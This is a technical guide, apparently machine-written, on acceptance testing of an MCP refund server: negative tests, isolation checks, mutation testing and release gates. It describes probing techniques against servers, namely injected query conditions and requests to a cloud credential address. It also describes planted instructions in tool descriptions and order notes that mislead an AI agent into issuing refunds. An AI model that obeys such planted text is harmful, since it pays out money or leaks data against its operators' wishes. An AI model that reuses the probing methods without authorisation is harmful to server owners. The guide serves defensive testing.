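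A reasonable rule is to put into an error only what the caller could learn through permitted calls. The maximum of 200.00 is in the input schema, so the server can repeat it. A support agent at shop A is allowed to know how much of order A-1002 can still be refunded, but shouldn't learn anything about B-2001, including whether it exists.

*AuthProbe* (2026), a tool that tests recruitment software for missing ownership checks, looks for this leak. It requests a record that belongs to someone else and then one that doesn't exist. If the first reply is "forbidden" and the second is "not found", an attacker can try possible record numbers and learn which ones exist. The tool rates the fault as low severity, and the fix is to answer "not found" in both cases. On the refund server, the tester requests B-2001 and an invented B-9999 and compares the status, code and wording of the replies.

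A server that passes this test makes the tester's work harder, because its refusal to show B-2001 looks the same from outside as a missing record, which is one of the accidents that cause false passes. The tester can tell the two apart only from the log, so a server that hides the reason for a refusal from callers has to record it there. This is also a small inconvenience for staff, since an agent who mistypes an order number gets the same unhelpful message.

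Developers shouldn't rely on protocol errors to hide details from the model. Model Context Protocol's rules for tools allow clients to pass these errors to the model, although its *Errors*, part of the documentation for the TypeScript kit, describes them as ones the model never sees. A person calling the server with a script can also read every reply in full. The tester should search all error texts for file paths, code fragments and database messages, none of which helps an honest caller.

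### The Corvus study

Someone who tests another organisation's server can't see its log or database, and has to judge from the replies alone. Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, did this for servers on the public internet in *Exposed by Design*. He or she found candidates through eleven sources, including package registries and search engines for connected systems. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, 640 different servers answered as MCP servers. A program called Corvus tested 414 of them. The other 226 had rejected every probe, sent replies that Corvus couldn't process or gone offline.

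Corvus has 34 test modules. Thirteen examine what a server declares about itself, and 21 interact with the server. Padilla left out the tests that try to overload a server. Many of the others compare a hostile call with a baseline, meaning an ordinary call to the same tool. In one case Corvus added an always-true condition to a document search. Padilla did not read the documents, but the reply was much longer than the baseline, which showed that the server had run the added condition as part of its database query.

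The best-known comparison uses response times. A server named epwforge had a tool that fetched any web address. When Corvus gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud provides machines with credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline. Corvus counts a difference of more than 5 seconds as confirmation. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect instead of refusing the address. It is weaker evidence for Padilla's conclusion that the credentials were within reach, because a failed connection can also take many seconds. The paper also describes the baseline in two ways, once as an address that leads nowhere and once as a harmless request. A tester with network access can avoid relying on delays by using a web server that logs requests, as in the `attach_photo` test.

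Corvus gives each finding a confidence score:

| Score | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Direct confirmation that code ran | Manual review |
| 71–84 | A large difference in time, or other strong evidence | Manual review |
| 40–70 | A moderate difference in time | In the report; manual review only at 70 |
| 1–39 | A match with suspicious wording | Left out of the report |

Padilla reviewed the findings that scored 70 or more to remove those caused by a rate limit or an intermediate server. For the most severe, Padilla built a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server before drafting a security advisory. This produced 68 reportable vulnerabilities, 19 of which were public when Padilla wrote the paper.

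Corvus flagged far more servers than the 68. It flagged 38 for command injection, 47 for hostile instructions in tool descriptions and 52 for accepting malformed messages, and one server can appear in several groups. The paper doesn't divide the 68 among these groups, so readers can't calculate how many flags were false alarms. Padilla asks readers to treat the flagged counts as estimates.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth. Padilla at one point calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but some of them required a fixed token or a key. Padilla counted the servers that let anyone call their tools without credentials in only one run, that of 21 July, and found 106 among 464, or about 23 percent. In the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, about 70 percent of servers did not use OAuth and 41 percent required no credentials.

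The choice of servers probably raised the 91.8 percent figure, because Corvus could not test servers that rejected it immediately. Padilla also writes that the tests covered only servers that required no authentication, but the paper reports fixed tokens and OAuth logins among the 414. Another prominent figure, 687 tools that can run system commands without a login, is based on the tools' names and descriptions. Padilla did not run harmful commands to confirm it, for good ethical reasons.

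Padilla both wrote the tests and decided which findings were real, working alone, and acknowledges the risk of bias. The thresholds are rules of thumb that Padilla adjusted from experience. Nobody has yet measured Corvus against a set of servers with known flaws.

Repeating the tests would be difficult, because 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. Nine of the missing servers were among the 41 that Padilla had rated critical. Their disappearance doesn't show that anyone repaired them, and the same software may be running at another address.

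## Running the tests as a condition of acceptance

If every check in the refund server were missing and a tester sent the 24 negative tests to the live system, the server would pay out 720.01 in ten refunds, export a customer list six times and reveal an order six times. Any of these calls may go through, so the tester has to set up the run so that no harm results if one does.

### Written permission

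Someone with authority over the refund server has to approve the tests in writing, because the calls look just like an attack. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends an assessment plan that states who may test which systems, how to handle sensitive data and what to do after an incident. The plan should also list off-limits systems and forbidden actions. The refund company would rule out the live payment service, real customers' records and any attempt to overload the server.

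If another company hosts the server, it usually has to consent in writing too. NIST also advises listing the testers' IP addresses in the plan so that administrators can tell the tests from a real attack. Administrators may silence alerts for those addresses, but they shouldn't exempt them from the gateway's rules, because the tester would then have a route that no other caller has.

The plan should also specify when to stop testing. A forbidden call that succeeds on a test copy is a finding, and the run continues, but one that succeeds on the live server is an incident. NIST recommends that testers then leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds.

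### A copy or the live server

A test copy runs the same program as the live server, with its own database and a stand-in for the payment service. The tester can try the whole permission table on it, including refunds that use up an order's value. But test environments are never identical to production, as Google's *Canarying Releases* points out, and NIST warns that the differences can make testers miss vulnerabilities. On a tool server, the differences can affect the controls under test.

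| Difference | What the tester would miss |
|---|---|
| The copy checks tokens, but a setting turns the checks off on the live server | All nine calls without valid credentials would succeed on the live server |
| The copy runs one process, the live server several | Two simultaneous refunds that together exceed the order's value |
| The copy has no gateway | Faults in how the gateway reads headers |
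| The copy's database account can read less than the live one | Missing server checks, because the database refuses the calls instead |
| The copy has an older input schema | Mistakes in the current limits |

Some differences are unavoidable, because the copy needs its own address, audience and payment credentials, and it has to trust the test signing key that the tester uses to make faulty tokens. A script should list every difference between the two sets of settings, and someone should explain each one. Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes a related practice, configuration tests, which examine how a program in production is actually configured and report any discrepancy with the file in version control. The company should repeat the comparison after release because, according to NIST, administrators sometimes tighten settings for an assessment and then change them back.

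Testing the live server avoids these differences, but a wrongly allowed call there does real damage, and a test of the rate limit could lock staff out. *Testing Production Systems Safely* (Türpe and Eichler, 2009) recommends reducing such risks by choosing test cases carefully, isolating parts of the system and taking organisational precautions. The refund company can run every test in the table on the copy and then make a few harmless calls on the live server.

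### Testing the test environment

The copy is safe only if it can't reach live systems. If someone left the real payment service's address in a settings file, the test refunds would pay out real money. The environment therefore needs its own negative test, an attempt to reach a live system that should fail.

The tester sets up a web server outside the test network and tries to reach it from the machine that runs the copy. The attempt should fail, and the outside server's log should stay empty. The tester also makes two allowed calls. A request to the same address from an ordinary machine shows that the outside server is running, and a request from the copy to the stand-in payment service shows that the copy's connection works.

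The tester should try the outside server's numeric address as well as its name, since a name lookup can fail even when the network is open. The other machines in the test network need the same test. A firewall might also block most of the internet but allow connections to the payment service, so the tester should read the firewall's list of permitted destinations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents during security evaluations of its AI models. Anthropic intended the evaluations to run offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Trying to reach an outside address beforehand would probably have revealed the fault. This is an inference, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supports it, saying that carefully validating all internet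 access paths would have helped surface the problem sooner.

One successful check doesn't cover later runs, because someone may change the network in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Moving the tests to another cloud provider can also change what a setting does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in its evaluation software's documentation that some network protections are not automatic with every provider, and tells users to verify isolation before relying on it.

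### The order of the run

The tester can now run the tests on the copy in this order:

1. Save the versions of the server, its settings, the permission table and the test script.
2. Create accounts for the reader, the support agent and the administrator at shop A, and one for a caller at shop B. Obtain the valid and faulty tokens for the table's callers.
3. Plant orders and invented customers in both shops.
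4. Check that the outside address is unreachable.
5. Take a snapshot of the database, the stand-in's payment records and any files the server can write.
6. Make the 8 allowed calls. If one fails, stop and find the cause.
7. Restore the snapshot, then run the 24 negative tests, each next to its paired allowed call.
8. Take another snapshot and compare it with the one from step 5.
9. Clean up.

The allowed calls come first to show that the copy works. The tester restores the snapshot before step 7 because the allowed calls include two refunds of 40.00 on order A-1001, which is worth 120.00. Otherwise, repeating them would bring total refunds to 160.00, and the server would correctly refuse the last refund.

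The tester checks the affected order after every call. The full snapshots can reveal effects elsewhere, such as a refused refund that leaves the order unchanged but adds 40.00 to the customer's store credit. The two snapshots should match apart from log entries and the known effects of allowed calls.

Clean-up matters because the administrator's test account can export customer data. NIST recommends giving each tester separate accounts and disabling or deleting them afterwards. The tester should also revoke the tokens and then try to log in with a deleted account, which should fail. If the company turns the copy into the live server, it first has to remove the test signing key, since anyone with that key can create an administrator's token.

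For every call, the tester stores the exact request and response, the state before and after, and the matching log entry. NIST also recommends recording the time, the type of test, the tool, the commands and the address of the test machine. Tokens are an exception, because anyone who can read the record could use one that is still valid. The record can instead contain a hash, a short code calculated from the token that identifies it without revealing it.

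*Conformance evidence*, the test record of the Elixir library, shows how to make a run repeatable. It gives the commands and a hash of the test software, so others can confirm they have the same version. It also reports that the library passed all 30 scored tests for the previous protocol revision and that the run used no exemptions.

### Gates in an AWS reference architecture

Some of the checks can run before the company deploys anything. *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) describes an example MCP server on Amazon's cloud with three layers of acceptance tests.

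The tests in the lowest layer run without the cloud and replace the database with a stand-in. They cover rejected tokens, handles that belong to someone else and two calls that try to advance the same record at once. The middle layer inspects the files that describe the deployment. For example, a script checks that the server's account has permission for exactly three database operations on one table. Both layers run automatically before deployment, so a permissions mistake can block a release.

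The top layer is manual and runs after an approved deployment to an isolated environment. Its script will not run on the production system or a shared development system. It first checks that nothing has called the server in the past 15 minutes, then makes one direct call to the server. It sends the gateway three requests, one without a token, one with a malformed token and one with an unsigned token. It then checks that the gateway's log entry for each request shows status 401 and no contact with the server. After another direct call, the script waits until the server's call counter settles at exactly two.

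The script thus proves that the gateway stopped all three requests. The two direct calls show that the counter works, but they bypass the gateway, so the script would also pass if the gateway rejected every token. A separate script checks for that failure by making successful calls with a real token. The three bad requests also never reach the deployed server's own token check, which Akuma tests only in the lowest layer.

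The refund company would have to add most of its permission table to these gates. The example has a single client, and Akuma treats business authorization inside the tools as out of scope. Approving production deployments is also up to whoever adopts the design.

### What blocks a release

The company should agree on the acceptance rules before the run, when nobody yet knows which rule will delay the release.

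| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A forbidden call pays money, reveals data or changes a record | Blocks the release |
| An allowed call fails | Blocks the release, and the negative tests paired with it don't count |
| A test is inconclusive, for example because of a timeout | Blocks the release until another run gives a clear result |
| No rule covers a call that moves money or exports data | Blocks the release until the owner decides |
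| The server refuses correctly but returns the wrong code | Doesn't block the release, but someone has to fix it by a set date |

Under the Model Context Protocol's SEP-2484, conformance tests produce a warning instead of a failure when a server doesn't meet a requirement marked SHOULD, and requirements marked MAY need no test. The detailed rule on missing scopes is a SHOULD, so a server that breaks it gets only a warning, and the company has to decide which warnings block a release.

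If the company wants to release the server despite a failed test, the person responsible for the money or data at risk should decide, not the developer who wants to ship. NIST sees a conflict of interest when one person conducts an assessment and is also responsible for addressing its findings. The decision-maker's authority is also limited, so a manager at shop A, for example, can't accept a fault that exposes shop B's customers. Often the company can avoid an exception by releasing the server without the faulty tool. The tester then calls the disabled tool by name to confirm that the server refuses the call.

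Plain's *MCP Conformance Testing* describes how Plain tracks known failures by listing them in a file that the test software reads. A listed test can fail without failing the run, but any other failure counts as a regression. The run also fails if a listed test passes, so developers have to delete outdated entries.

Plain's file contains 15 exemptions in four groups, each with a written reason. All are for features that Plain hasn't built, and each covers a whole test scenario. The documentation advises developers to exempt single checks once a scenario partly passes, because otherwise the checks that already pass could start failing unnoticed. Judging by its name, one exempt scenario covers tampering with data that a server sends out and later receives back. If developers built that feature but kept the exemption, a failed tampering test would not fail the run.

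The file has no names or expiry dates. That may be enough for missing features, but a failed negative test usually means that someone can do something forbidden. The refund company's entries should therefore cover one call each and include both. Suppose the server reveals whether another shop's order exists:

```yaml
- test: find_order for B-2001 and B-9999, reader at shop A
  expected: the same reply for both
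  observed: '"forbidden" for B-2001, "not found" for B-9999'
  reason: the fix changes error handling shared by all tools
  accepted_by: head of customer data
  accepted_on: 2026-12-05
  expires: 2027-01-15
```

From 16 January, the script treats this failure as new and blocks the next release. It should also alert the person who accepted the exception, since the faulty server is still running.

In an emergency, the company may have to release a fix before the full run finishes. Google advises keeping the tests running at higher priority and attaching any failures to the early release as soon as they appear. It also recommends making each early release easy to notice, for example by filing a bug report that asks for a better solution next time.

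### Safe checks on the live server

After deployment, the tester repeats a few tests on the live server. Google's reason for repeating requests that have already passed elsewhere is that nobody has tested the live combination of servers, gateways and databases before.

Google sorts test requests into bad ones, good ones that are safe to repeat in production and good ones that aren't. On a tool server, the bad requests need the same division, because a missing check would let them succeed. The refund company could create two extra shops on the live system, T1 and T2, with invented customers and orders, and run these checks:

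| Call on the live server | Harm if the server allows it |
|---|---|
| `find_order` for T1's order, no token | Reveals an invented order |
| The same call with a genuine token for another service | Reveals an invented order |
| The same call with a token signed by the test key | Reveals an invented order |
| `find_order` for T2's order, reader at T1 | Reveals an invented order |
| `export_customers` for T1, reader at T1 | Exports invented customers |
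| `issue_refund` of 0.00 on T1's order, support agent at T1 | Pays nothing |

In the paired allowed calls, T1's reader looks up T1's order and T1's administrator exports T1's list. The token signed by the test key should be correct in every other way, so that the call's result depends only on whether the live server still trusts the key.

The list omits a refund of 200.01 because that call would pay out money if the upper limit were missing. The tester can instead compare the maximum in the live input schema with the one on the copy, though this is weaker evidence than a refusal.

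These checks need permanent accounts, which conflicts with the advice to delete test accounts. The company can reduce the risk of keeping them by giving them access only to T1, issuing them short-lived tokens, and raising an alert when anyone uses them outside the scheduled checks. If the system runs the checks on each newly started server before sending it traffic, a version that fails never receives calls from users.

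### When to run the tests again

An acceptance applies to one version of the server, with one set of settings and one permission table. After a change to any of these, the company may need to repeat only some of the tests.

| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| New tool | The new tool as every caller, and a fresh comparison of the tool lists |
| Changed input schema | Missing and undeclared fields, and values at each limit |
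| New scope or role | Every tool as the new caller, and scopes with similar names |
| New gateway | The whole table, through the gateway and directly, and mismatched headers |
| New login service or signing key | All calls without valid credentials, including a token signed with the old key |
| New protocol revision | The whole table with updated expected replies, and the new conformance tests |

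After the login service changes, the allowed calls may fail for a harmless reason. The current revision of the Model Context Protocol forbids clients from reusing credentials with a different authorization server, so they must register again first.

If another company runs the server, that company can change it without notice. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change. The refund company can save the `tools/list` results from the acceptance run and compare them with the current list every day. If the lists differ, it should suspend the acceptance until the tester has run the affected tests. A tool can change while its listing stays the same, so the acceptance also needs an expiry date.

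The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of all deployed MCP servers and tools with their versions, and regularly scanning the network for servers that are outdated, need no login or run without approval. If the company adds the date of the last acceptance run to the inventory, it can see which servers have changed since then.

A server can also fall behind without changing, because the authorization rules change. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) traces those rules through five revisions and warns that older servers may not have kept up.

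| Revision | Authorization rules | Possible gap in a server accepted earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None, so developers chose their own methods | – |
| 26 March 2025 | Adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1 | It uses a home-made key, or no login |
| 18 June 2025 | Treats tool servers as OAuth resource servers and requires clients to say which server a token is for | It accepts tokens meant for other services |
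| 25 November 2025 | Recommends identifying clients by the web address of a document about them | Its login service supports only older kinds of registration |
| 28 July 2026 | Deprecates dynamic registration and requires clients to check the issuer during login | Its login service still lets anyone register a client |

Suppose a company accepted a server in April 2025 after testing it against a permission table that had no column for tokens meant for other services. The server could have passed every test and still lack an audience check. Repeating the same tests wouldn't reveal the gap, so the tester has to update the table for each revision before running them again.

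The intervals between these revisions ranged from 12 to 35 weeks, so testing once a year would leave some servers more than one revision behind. Companies get more notice before a deprecated feature is removed, because the protocol's policy keeps it for at least twelve months. Dynamic registration should therefore remain in the specification until at least July 2027. A company whose clients still depend on it can list it with its other exceptions and set an expiry date before then.

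## What a clean run shows

Suppose the refund server refused all 24 forbidden calls for the right reasons, the records show no unwanted effects, and the 8 allowed calls succeeded. This shows that one version of the server, with one set of settings, handled these 32 calls correctly. Whether it would refuse other forbidden calls is an inference, and its strength depends on the list of tests. As Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013) point out in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, a system may withstand a set of attack scripts only because the scripts are weak.

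### Switching off one check at a time

Mutation testing measures how well a list of tests detects faults. The tester makes a copy of the server with one deliberate fault, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If at least one test fails, the list has caught the mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the number made.

The refund server has seven checks, so the simplest version needs seven mutants, each with one check switched off.

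| Check switched off | Tests that should now fail | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Token present | Each tool, called without a token | 3 |
| Expiry | Each tool, called with an expired token | 3 |
| Audience | Each tool, called with a token for another server | 3 |
| Scope | The reader's refund, and exports by the reader and the support agent | 3 |
| Shop ownership | All calls for shop B's records | 6 |
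| Argument limits | The five bad sets of arguments | 5 |
| Running total | The third refund of 200.00 on order A-1002 | 1 |

The full list catches all seven. If the tester had left out the caller with another server's token, perhaps because such tokens are a nuisance to produce, the other 21 tests would all pass on a server without an audience check. The shorter list would then score 6 out of 7, or 86 percent. Knowing which check was missed is more useful than knowing the score, because the tester can then add a call for it.

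Seven mutants are a coarse measure because a developer might apply a check to two tools and forget the third. A finer set has one mutant for each of the first five checks on each of the three tools, which makes 15. The minimum, the maximum, the type of the amount and the ban on undeclared fields add 4, and the running total adds 1. The 24 tests catch 19 of these 20 mutants.

The one fault the 24 tests miss is a missing scope check on `find_order`. Every test caller with a valid token has `orders:read`, so no test tries a lookup with a valid token that lacks that scope. The tester can add a 25th test in which a caller at shop A with only `customers:export` in its token looks up order A-1001.

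A mutant can also weaken a check instead of removing it. For example, none of the 24 tests would catch a mutant that lets administrators exceed the limit of 200.00. Some changes have no effect, such as replacing "at most 200.00" with "less than 200.01" when the server handles only whole cents. Testers call such a version an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, because no test could catch it.

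The mutation run can itself produce false results. If removing a check stops the program from starting, every test ends in a connection error, and a badly written script would count the mutant as caught. The tester should first run the list on an unmodified copy, then confirm on each mutant that the allowed calls still work. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes seven occasions when the measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing, including one that returned a perfect score.

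### Checks that hide each other

Sometimes the server still refuses a call after the tester has removed the check that should stop it. Without the token check, the refund server might treat a caller with no token as a caller with no scopes, and the scope check would then refuse all three calls. A tester who looked only for a refusal would conclude that the list can't catch a missing token check, but comparing the replies would show status 403 instead of the expected 401, and the log would show a different reason.

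The payment service can hide a fault in the same way. A real one may refuse to refund more than the customer paid, which would hide the server's missing check on the running total. The stand-in should therefore pay any refund the server requests.

In *Test-Driven Assessment of Access Control in Legacy Applications*, Le Traon, Mouelhi and colleagues measured this kind of overlap while studying how easily companies can change their access rules. In three systems, they changed one rule at a time, switched off the visible check for that rule, and tested whether the system then behaved as the new rule required. In a system for virtual meetings, 36 of 56 changes failed, and in an auction system 22 of 34 did. The failed changes were all attempts to allow more access, and the cause was usually the program's design. In one case, the code representing a secretary had no connection to personnel accounts,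 so a secretary could not update them whatever the rules allowed. Every change worked in the third system, which the researchers had built to avoid such constraints.

Two overlapping checks make a server safer, but a single refusal can't show that both work. To find out, the tester switches off each check separately and then both together. If the server refuses the call with either one off but allows it with both off, each check can stop the call by itself. If the server still refuses with both off, something else is stopping the call, and the tester has to find it before trusting the test.

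### How strong real test lists are

Mutation testing dates from the 1970s. Researchers first used it on ordinary programs and later on access policies written in XACML, a standard language for writing rules that permit or deny requests. Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, took 11 such policies and defined 11 kinds of fault, such as turning a "deny" into a "permit" or making a rule apply to every request. This gave 906 mutants, or faulty versions of the policies. They then compared three sets of test requests.

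| Requests | Average number per policy | Rules exercised | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| A small selection from the random set, exercising the same rules | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Requests built by reversing each rule and finding a request that the two versions answer differently | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

The figures are averages over the 11 policies. The third set exercised nearly every rule but still missed about 40 percent of the mutants. A request can reach a rule without revealing a fault in it, just as the reader's lookup of A-1001 passes through the scope check on `find_order` without testing it. On a policy for running a conference, 50 random requests reached no rule and caught none of the 82 mutants, while 15 constructed requests caught 79.

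These scores are probably somewhat too low, because Martin and Xie could not reliably identify equivalent mutants. The requests caught fewer than 11 percent of the mutants that changed how a policy resolves conflicts between rules, and many mutants of that kind may have been equivalent.

In a later paper, *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon found that tests built only from the lists of roles, permissions and circumstances caught about as many faults as the same number of random tests. Some of the methods that also used the policy's rules caught considerably more.

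Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, went further and built the tests from the mutants. For each mutant, a program looks for a request that meets three conditions:

1. The request reaches the changed rule.
2. The changed rule gives a different answer from the original.
3. The difference affects the final decision, so no other rule hides it.

The refund server's six tests against shop B meet all three conditions because each breaks only one rule. If no request can meet the conditions, the mutant is equivalent. Tests built to meet them caught every non-equivalent mutant in all the policies Xu and colleagues tried. The best earlier method had scored at least 97.7 percent on older example policies, but only 51 to 74 percent on four new ones.

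The perfect score follows from the method, because each test is generated to catch a particular mutant. It shows that a policy is free of the faults the researchers thought of. Reaching that score with a short list of tests can take a long time. For a policy with 640 rules, the program produced 3,843 tests in about three minutes, but needed 36 hours to produce a list of 1,964 without duplicates.

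A score also depends on who chose the faults. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn written access rules into a formal policy and then verifies the result. The verifier detected 98.7 to 99.9 percent of the faults that its developers had designed around its verification steps, but 72.6 to 75.2 percent of faults from a separate classification. The refund server's seven mutants resemble the first set, since the same person may have listed the checks and written the tests.

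Hill applied the method to a program that verifies evidence about the results of AI agents. The program had 112 statements that reject bad input, and Hill deleted them one at a time. In 75 cases, every existing test still passed. Hill then fixed four known flaws and added tests for them, but the tests still caught only the same 37 of the original deletions. The fixes had raised the total to 119 statements, and after Hill wrote a test for each remaining refusal, the tests caught 112 of the 119 deletions. Hill wrote both the program and the tests, and this is only one program, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. Still, if a company adds a test only after each incident, its list may grow without covering the checks that nobody has broken yet.

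*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which switched off five protections in a system that controls AI agents' tool calls. The paper's 43 tests caught all five changes, with between 2 and 15 tests failing each time. The paper adds that so few changes can't establish that the tests are adequate, and the same caution applies to a score of 7 out of 7 on the refund server.

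### How many times to repeat a call

A company may run several copies of the same server, and one may have different settings. Under the previous revision of MCP, a session identifier tied a client to the copy that had issued it (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a tester who repeated a call within one session reached the same copy every time. Since the 2026-07-28 revision, any request may reach any copy.

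Suppose the refund company runs four copies, and one of them still has old settings without the audience check. A load balancer, the program that distributes requests among the copies, picks one at random for each call. A call with another server's token then has a 75 percent chance of reaching a correct copy, and the probability that all of n such calls do so is

```text
P(n refusals in a row) = 0.75ⁿ
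```

Ten calls leave a 5.6 percent chance of missing the faulty copy, and 11 leave a 4.2 percent chance, so the tester needs 11 calls to have at least a 95 percent chance of catching it. The tester needs 29 calls if one copy in 10 is faulty, and 59 if one in 20 is.

Only three of the 24 negative tests use a token for another server, so only those three can find this fault. The chance that all three miss the faulty copy is 42 percent. If the old settings instead lacked the limit on the total, which only one test covers, the chance of missing the fault would be 75 percent. The tester should repeat each kind of call 11 times, using a new order wherever the call depends on earlier refunds.

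Load balancers often don't choose at random. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the revision mentions a round-robin load balancer, which sends requests to each copy in turn. If nobody else is using the system, four identical calls in a row reach all four copies. But a tester who alternates each negative test with its paired allowed call would send the negative tests only to copies 1 and 3, even over a hundred repetitions.

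It's better to send the tests to each copy directly, if the network allows it, or to have every log entry name the copy that handled the call. The tester can then confirm that every copy has refused every kind of call, without relying on probability.

### The rule of three

Some faults appear only occasionally, even on a single copy. If the server wrongly accepts a forbidden call with probability p each time, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a simple approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

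```text
p ≈ 3 / n
```

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 300 refusals and no acceptance can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. This bound holds if the test calls are independent and representative of the calls to which the rate is supposed to apply.

Hand-picked test cases don't meet these assumptions. The tester picked 24 different calls to exercise particular checks on the refund server, so applying the rule to their 24 refusals would give a meaningless figure, a failure rate below 12.5 percent. Repeating a call adds almost no evidence about other calls, because a server that refuses the reader's lookup of B-2001 once will normally refuse it 300 times.

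Even a valid rate would offer little assurance against an attacker, because someone who discovers that the server accepts `"-5.00"` as text will send that value every time, however rare it is among ordinary requests.

The rule does suit faults that depend on chance. The tester could send 300 pairs of simultaneous refunds, each pair on a fresh order. If no pair exceeds its order's value, the rate of overpayment under those conditions is probably below 1 percent. The result would not apply to a busier server or a slower payment service. The rule also suits random samples of real activity. If the company checks a random 300 of last month's refunds against the permission table and finds no violations, it can be fairly confident that violations made up less than 1 percent of that month's refunds.

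### Harm without a forbidden call

A negative test needs a call that breaks a rule, but some harmful calls break none. The refund server could still repay an order that the customer never paid for, because nobody wrote a rule against it. Mutation testing can't reveal the missing rule, since there is no check to remove. Hill found by hand four ways to get false results past the verifier, one of which exploited a requirement that the program had no refusal for. Hill also cites a study by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five programs, in which common kinds of mutants corresponded to 73 percent of the faults and no mutant corresponded to 17 percent.

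Permitted calls can also do harm in combination. The reader at shop A may look up any of the shop's orders but may not call `export_customers`. A script with the reader's token could still assemble much of the customer list by looking up every order. A support agent could refund 200.00 on each of 50 orders and pay out 10,000.00 without exceeding a limit. The owner can set a daily limit to restrict a sequence they foresee, and the tester can then test that limit like any other, but nobody will foresee every sequence.

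A misled model can cause harm with a single permitted call, such as the refund that a hidden note on order A-1001 might prompt.

The tests also cover only the route the tester used. An older web service might let the same staff reach the same orders without the refund server's checks. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that covers several such routes and rejected all 24 single faults its developers introduced into its configuration. They note that this doesn't replace checking that the routes on their list match those on the installed system.

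Finally, the server may change after the run. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool's description, code or behaviour still matches what was approved. A server can load code from elsewhere while it runs, so its behaviour can change without a new version of the main program. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker takes over an approved server and adds instructions for stealing data to the description of a file-reading tool. Comparing the tool lists daily would expose the altered description, and keeping the server on one exact version would guard against some other changes.

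### How much the limits matter

Most reported failures are much simpler than those that take elaborate attacks to find. About four in ten of the public servers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed required no credentials, and the authorization faults that developers reported on GitHub all came from missing checks. One call without a token, or one for another customer's record, would expose many of these faults. A company with an untested server will therefore probably find more faults by running the 24 tests than by trying elaborate attacks for the same amount of time.

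Ordinary tests are a poor substitute for calls that should be refused, even when the faults are simple. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 altered copies, or mutants, of ten systems in which several AI agents share tools, and ran the agents 29,601 times. The changes included deleting restrictions on tools and redirecting calls to the wrong tool. A mutant counted as caught if a forbidden tool call revealed the change. By that measure, the best of three ordinary test suites caught 55.9 percent of the mutants, while a suite that tried every permission and restriction caught all of them.

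Ordinary test suites did worst on mutants in which the researchers had deleted a restriction, catching 19 to 28 percent of them. These faults did no immediate harm in this setup, though, because nothing else had granted access to the tool, so it remained unavailable.

The objection is weaker as a reason to stop after a clean run. Researchers who survey thousands of servers rely on calls that a script can repeat with little effort, so they find simple faults most easily. A harmful sequence of permitted calls looks like normal use and may never appear in a bug report. The failures involving Supabase and GitHub, for example, came from broad credentials and planted instructions. Once a server passes the negative tests, the simple faults are mostly gone, and harder-to-find faults make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

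### Methods that cover the gaps

Each of the following methods can find something that the negative tests miss.

| Method | What it could find on the refund server | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A hidden debugging tool, or a lookup that pays out pending refunds | The reviewer may not see the live server's settings |
| Formal policy analysis | Any request that the written rules wrongly allow | The program may not follow the written rules |
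| Monitoring | A script that looks up every order, or a server that has changed | It often detects harm only after it has begun |
| Red-teaming through an agent | A customer's note that makes the assistant issue a refund | Results vary from run to run |

A code reviewer can establish that every tool uses the same function to check tokens, which would take many calls to show from outside. A reviewer can also notice missing checks. For example, if the refund code never checks whether the customer paid, the reviewer can ask the owner whether it should.

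Formal policy analysis examines the rules mathematically, so it can cover every possible request instead of a selection. Martin and Xie describe Margrave, a tool that checks an XACML policy against a stated property, such as "no caller at shop A can read shop B's orders". If the property is false, Margrave produces a request that violates it, which the tester can add to the list. Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy and produce requests whose outcomes differ between them, which the owner could use to review a change before release.

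The tool supports only part of XACML, and someone has to write each property in a formal language. The refund company keeps its rules in program code and a table, so it would have to translate them first. Even a complete proof would apply only to the translated rules. Negative tests run against the program itself, which is why Martin and Xie regard verification and testing as complementary.

Monitoring can detect patterns that aren't visible in a single request. The company could raise an alert when one caller looks up far more orders than staff normally need, or when a shop's daily refunds jump. It should also track the number of refusals. If staff usually trigger 20 refusals a day through mistyped order numbers and expired tokens, and that number drops to zero after a release, the new version may have lost a check.

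To test the case of a misled assistant, a red team can plant notes in test orders and record which refunds the model attempts. Better instructions may reduce these attempts, but the company may also require the agent to confirm every refund in a separate window. The permission table then needs a new row for a refund without a confirmation.
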